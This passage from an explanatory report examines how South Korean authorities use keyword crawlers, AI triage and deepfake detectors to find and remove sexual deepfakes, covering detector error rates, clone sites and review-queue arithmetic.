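The virtual PC is probably a safety measure, since pornography sites often carry malicious software and staff can discard an infected virtual machine. Automatic capture saves evidence before a monitor reviews the post, but a monitor still has to identify the person in the video.

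The commission presented the system as a supplement to human monitoring, whereas its August 2024 plan had relied on more than doubling the number of monitors. DigitalToday gave no cost, list of sites, error rate or launch date, but the system was running by 19 May 2026. Judging the system would require knowing what share of the pages it captures are lawful or irrelevant, and what share of the illegal pages on its target sites it misses.

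The number of correction requests can't replace those figures. Correction requests about sexual deepfakes seem to have fallen sharply in July and August 2026, when the system was already in use. There may have been less to find, or the system may have found many cases that were still waiting for a decision.

A keyword search misses posts that use slang or altered spellings instead of the keywords. 이현우, 이수빈 and colleagues noted in *디지털 성범죄 추적을 위한 트위터 크롤링 기법 연구* (2023) that Twitter users do this to get around blocked search terms, and that there are too many posts to identify every criminal one. They still found keywords useful for collecting links, codes and hashtags that pointed to material on Telegram, Discord and Line. Searching public posts can therefore lead investigators to a closed chat group, but it can't show them what members share inside.

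The system also misses images with no caption and sites that the commission has not put on its target list. It probably works best for celebrities, because people who post fakes of a pop idol use the idol's name so that fans will find them. Someone who posts a fake of a classmate may use only a nickname, or no name at all. In such cases, a report from someone who recognises the victim is still likely to matter more than the software.

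### How the commission found 64 deepfake generators

이데일리 reported that the commission used "focused monitoring" to find the 64 AI sites it got blocked in August 2026. The OECD's AI-written summary, *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations*, adds that the sites were overseas. The commission may have used the keyword system, human monitors or both. Sites like these should be fairly easy to find with keywords, because they need to attract customers.

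Keeping them blocked is harder. About two in three of the access blocks requested against copyright-infringing sites were for clones of already blocked sites, whose operators had changed the address, according to 이데일리's *불법사이트 차단 3건 중 2건이 ‘복제판’…방미통위 “우회 차단 한계* (2026). There is no equivalent figure for deepfake generators, but their operators can do the same, so some of the 64 may have been back within days.

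### The commission's plans for AI

In May 2026 an official promised to upgrade the keyword system, but DigitalToday's report gives no deadline or technical details. In July, as 박 reported, the commission said it would step up its constant monitoring of overseas platforms that spread deepfakes, but neither promise mentioned AI.

As part of the reorganisation, the commission set up a Digital Innovation Team in its planning office on 31 August and moved IT staff from other departments into it. The team manages and upgrades the systems that support review, and it is supposed to introduce AI and automate some of the work, 박 reported. AI-assisted review was still only planned at the time of the announcement, and the commission did not name a tool or say which of the four tasks it would help with. A single IT team may well be useful even without AI, since the search software has to work with the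 review system.

A more concrete AI plan belongs to other bodies. On 25 June 2026 the media regulator, the interior ministry and the gender equality ministry signed an agreement on detecting sexual deepfakes. When someone submits a suspected deepfake, an AI model is to make a first check, and officials will use the result in deletion, blocking and victim support. 홍 (2026), in *방미통위·행안부·성평등부, AI로 딥페이크 범죄 대응*, set out who does what:

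- The interior ministry improves the detection model and shares it.
- The gender equality ministry uses it alongside a commercial detector that it already has, and writes rules for handling victims' footage securely.
- The media regulator works with platforms on deletion and blocking, and shares information with other agencies about reposted and altered copies.

The commission did not sign the agreement, and 홍 did not report that it would receive the model. Digital Policy Alert lists the same three signatories but calls the media regulator the "Communications Commission", a name readers could confuse with the commission that reviews the videos. The interior ministry could still share the model with the commission. The commission also took part in a meeting about site blocking and deepfakes on 30 July, according to 송 (2026), in *성평등부·경찰청, 디지털성범죄 매달 공동 대응…불법사이트 3만개 분석*, but this does not show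 that it has the model.

The police are developing detectors too. In October 2026 they announced a plan to analyse video, sound and text together, for example by checking whether a person's lips match the voice (박, 2026, *딥페이크부터 보이스피싱·해킹까지…정부, AI 범죄 대응체계 만든다*). They also want to trace which program made a fake and how it spread. That would help catch offenders but would not directly speed up the commission's decisions.

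The government's August plan against illegal sites could affect those decisions more than any detector. The plan would use AI to predict how a site will change its address, find the new one, and analyse whether the site is illegal and how similar it is to known sites. The commission would treat identical or similar sites as already reviewed, according to 서's report for iNews24. If clones are as common among these sites as among copyright-infringing ones, this could spare commissioners a lot of repeated work.

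The plan would also bring software closer to making the legal decision. A lawful site that the software mistook for a clone could be blocked without commissioners looking at it. A person should therefore confirm each match, which takes much less time than a new review. The plan covers whole sites, so it would not help with a new deepfake on a large social network. As of August, it was only a proposal.

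### The support centre's AI system

The best published figures on AI in this field come from the national support centre for victims, which is part of an institute under the gender equality ministry. The centre helps victims and asks platforms to delete material, but it does not make the commission's legal decisions. In July 2025, the science and gender equality ministries started an AI project to combat the online sexual exploitation of children, according to Financial News' *Government to Tackle Digital Sex Crimes Against Children and Adolescents* (2025). The gender equality ministry announced the centre's new system on 1 April 2026.

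One part of the system automates and records deletion requests to about 20,000 websites. Another searches social media and chat apps for sexual exploitation material involving children and teenagers, and for posts that try to lure them. To assess a post, the AI looks for keywords, reads text inside images, checks for nudity and compares similar images. The centre also has a separate deepfake detector, according to asiae.co.kr's *Digital Sexual Crime Materials Automatically Detected and Reported 24/7 by AI*.

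In November the centre showed reporters how the search works. It uses about 220 keywords on 14 platforms, and the centre wants to cover 139 platforms by 2027. The AI gives its assessment and reasons to a member of staff, who decides whether to approve a report. The system then fills in the information that the platform or authority requires. Jung (2026), in *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes*, reported the results:

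| Measure | 2025 | With the AI system, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases per worker per day | 20.8 | 202.1 |
| Total cases | 45,438 in the full year | 96,210 from April to September |
| Average cases per month | 3,787 | 16,035 |

Daily cases per worker rose 9.7-fold, while average monthly cases, calculated from the totals, rose 4.2-fold. If both measures cover the same work, the centre must have assigned fewer than half as many workers to it as before. That could be a good use of the technology, since it frees people to support victims. The daily figure may instead come from a shorter period or a narrower group of staff. Either way, the 4.2-fold rise better reflects how much more work the centre did.

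According to EconoTimes' *South Korea's AI System Raises Child Sexual Abuse Removal-Request Processing 9.7-Fold* (2026), these cases are requests to remove child sexual abuse material, and the totals do not count confirmed removals. AI can fill in a form in under a minute, but the platform still has to delete the file. In 2025, 28.5% of the centre's takedown requests went unfulfilled, about the same as the 29% for 2020 to mid-2024. When the centre could locate a site's server, it was overseas at least 95.5% of the time. If 28.5% of the 96,210 requests also went unfulfilled, that would be about 27,400 requests. The true number could be quite different, because platforms may respond faster to requests about child abuse material than to other requests.

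This evidence doesn't show how fast the commission works, because the centre has its own staff, software and caseload and can send a request to a platform without waiting for commissioners to vote. The centre's success does suggest that the commission could automate much of its paperwork. But that success may also add to the commission's work, because when a foreign site refuses to delete a video, the usual fallback is to have the commission get it blocked in Korea.

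### How well detectors work on unfamiliar deepfakes

Kim Mi-soon, who runs the centre, said its AI was catching deepfakes that people have trouble spotting by eye. Jung's article gives no error rate for the detector, and 홍 gives none for the interior ministry's model.

Research published in 2026 suggests that good results in testing may not carry over to real cases. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and other Irish institutions reviewed 50 methods for detecting fake images, video and audio, using 10 datasets, and found that performance fell on data unlike what the detectors had trained on. The reported drop is 10–15% in one place in the paper and 15–20% in its conclusion, according to 박 (2026), in *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야*. If a detector that catches 90 out of 100 fakes in testing lost 15 percentage points on a new generator, it would miss 25 fakes instead of 10.

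Detectors are also more likely to make mistakes on compressed or edited files, and people who repost videos often compress, crop or re-record them. In the study, attackers who knew a detector's inner workings could fool an undefended one 81% to 96% of the time. That attack is less of a concern if the government keeps its model secret, but compression can cause errors even when the person reposting a video knows nothing about the detector.

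Watermarks, the hidden marks that some AI companies put in their output, won't reliably identify sexual deepfakes. They can disappear when someone crops and compresses a file, and sites that make these deepfakes have little reason to add them.

Detectors can also mistake real footage for fake. If a sex video of a real person turns out to be genuine, though, commissioners can still issue a correction request, because it may count as illegal filming. Detectors can't identify the person or determine whether they consented, and an image they correctly label as synthetic may show someone who does not exist.

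The more serious danger is that staff drop cases because the detector finds nothing, and a convincing fake of an unknown student could pass for ordinary pornography. It would be safer to use the detector to move likely deepfakes up the queue and have a person check the rest, especially when someone has reported the video.

### Why faster searching can lengthen the queue

If the commission receives or finds 300 cases a day and can decide 350, it can decide every case the same day. These numbers, and those in the table, are illustrative. If new software then doubles the cases to 600 a day while the commission can still decide only 350, the queue grows by 250 cases a day and reaches 7,500 after 30 days. A case that joins the queue at that point waits about 21 days.

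| Illustrative scenario | Cases needing a decision per day | Decisions possible per day | Queue after 30 days | Wait for a new case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new software | 300 | 350 | 0 | Same day |
| Software doubles the cases | 600 | 350 | 7,500 | About 21 days |
| Platforms remove 40% before review | 360 | 350 | 300 | About 1 day |
| The commission speeds up its decisions | 600 | 600 | 0 | Same day |
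| No commissioners in office | 600 | 0 | 18,000 | Until review restarts |

The software can still help in the second scenario. A 21-day wait is an improvement for a video that nobody would otherwise have found for three months. But people who would have reported a video anyway wait longer. A student who used to get a same-day decision now waits behind thousands of fakes of pop idols that the software found.

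The commission could avoid this by deciding victims' reports first. If 50 of the 600 daily cases came from victims, it could decide them all the same day and still decide 300 others. The queue would grow just as fast, but it would contain only cases found by software. The commission's plan for emergency reviews is a step toward this, though it has not published separate waiting times for reported cases and those found by software.

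The third scenario shows how much voluntary removal can shorten the queue. The August plan would also let some cases bypass it. The gender equality minister could directly ask telecom operators to block sites that keep ignoring deletion requests, 서 reported. For the remaining cases, the commission would have to make decisions faster as well as search faster.
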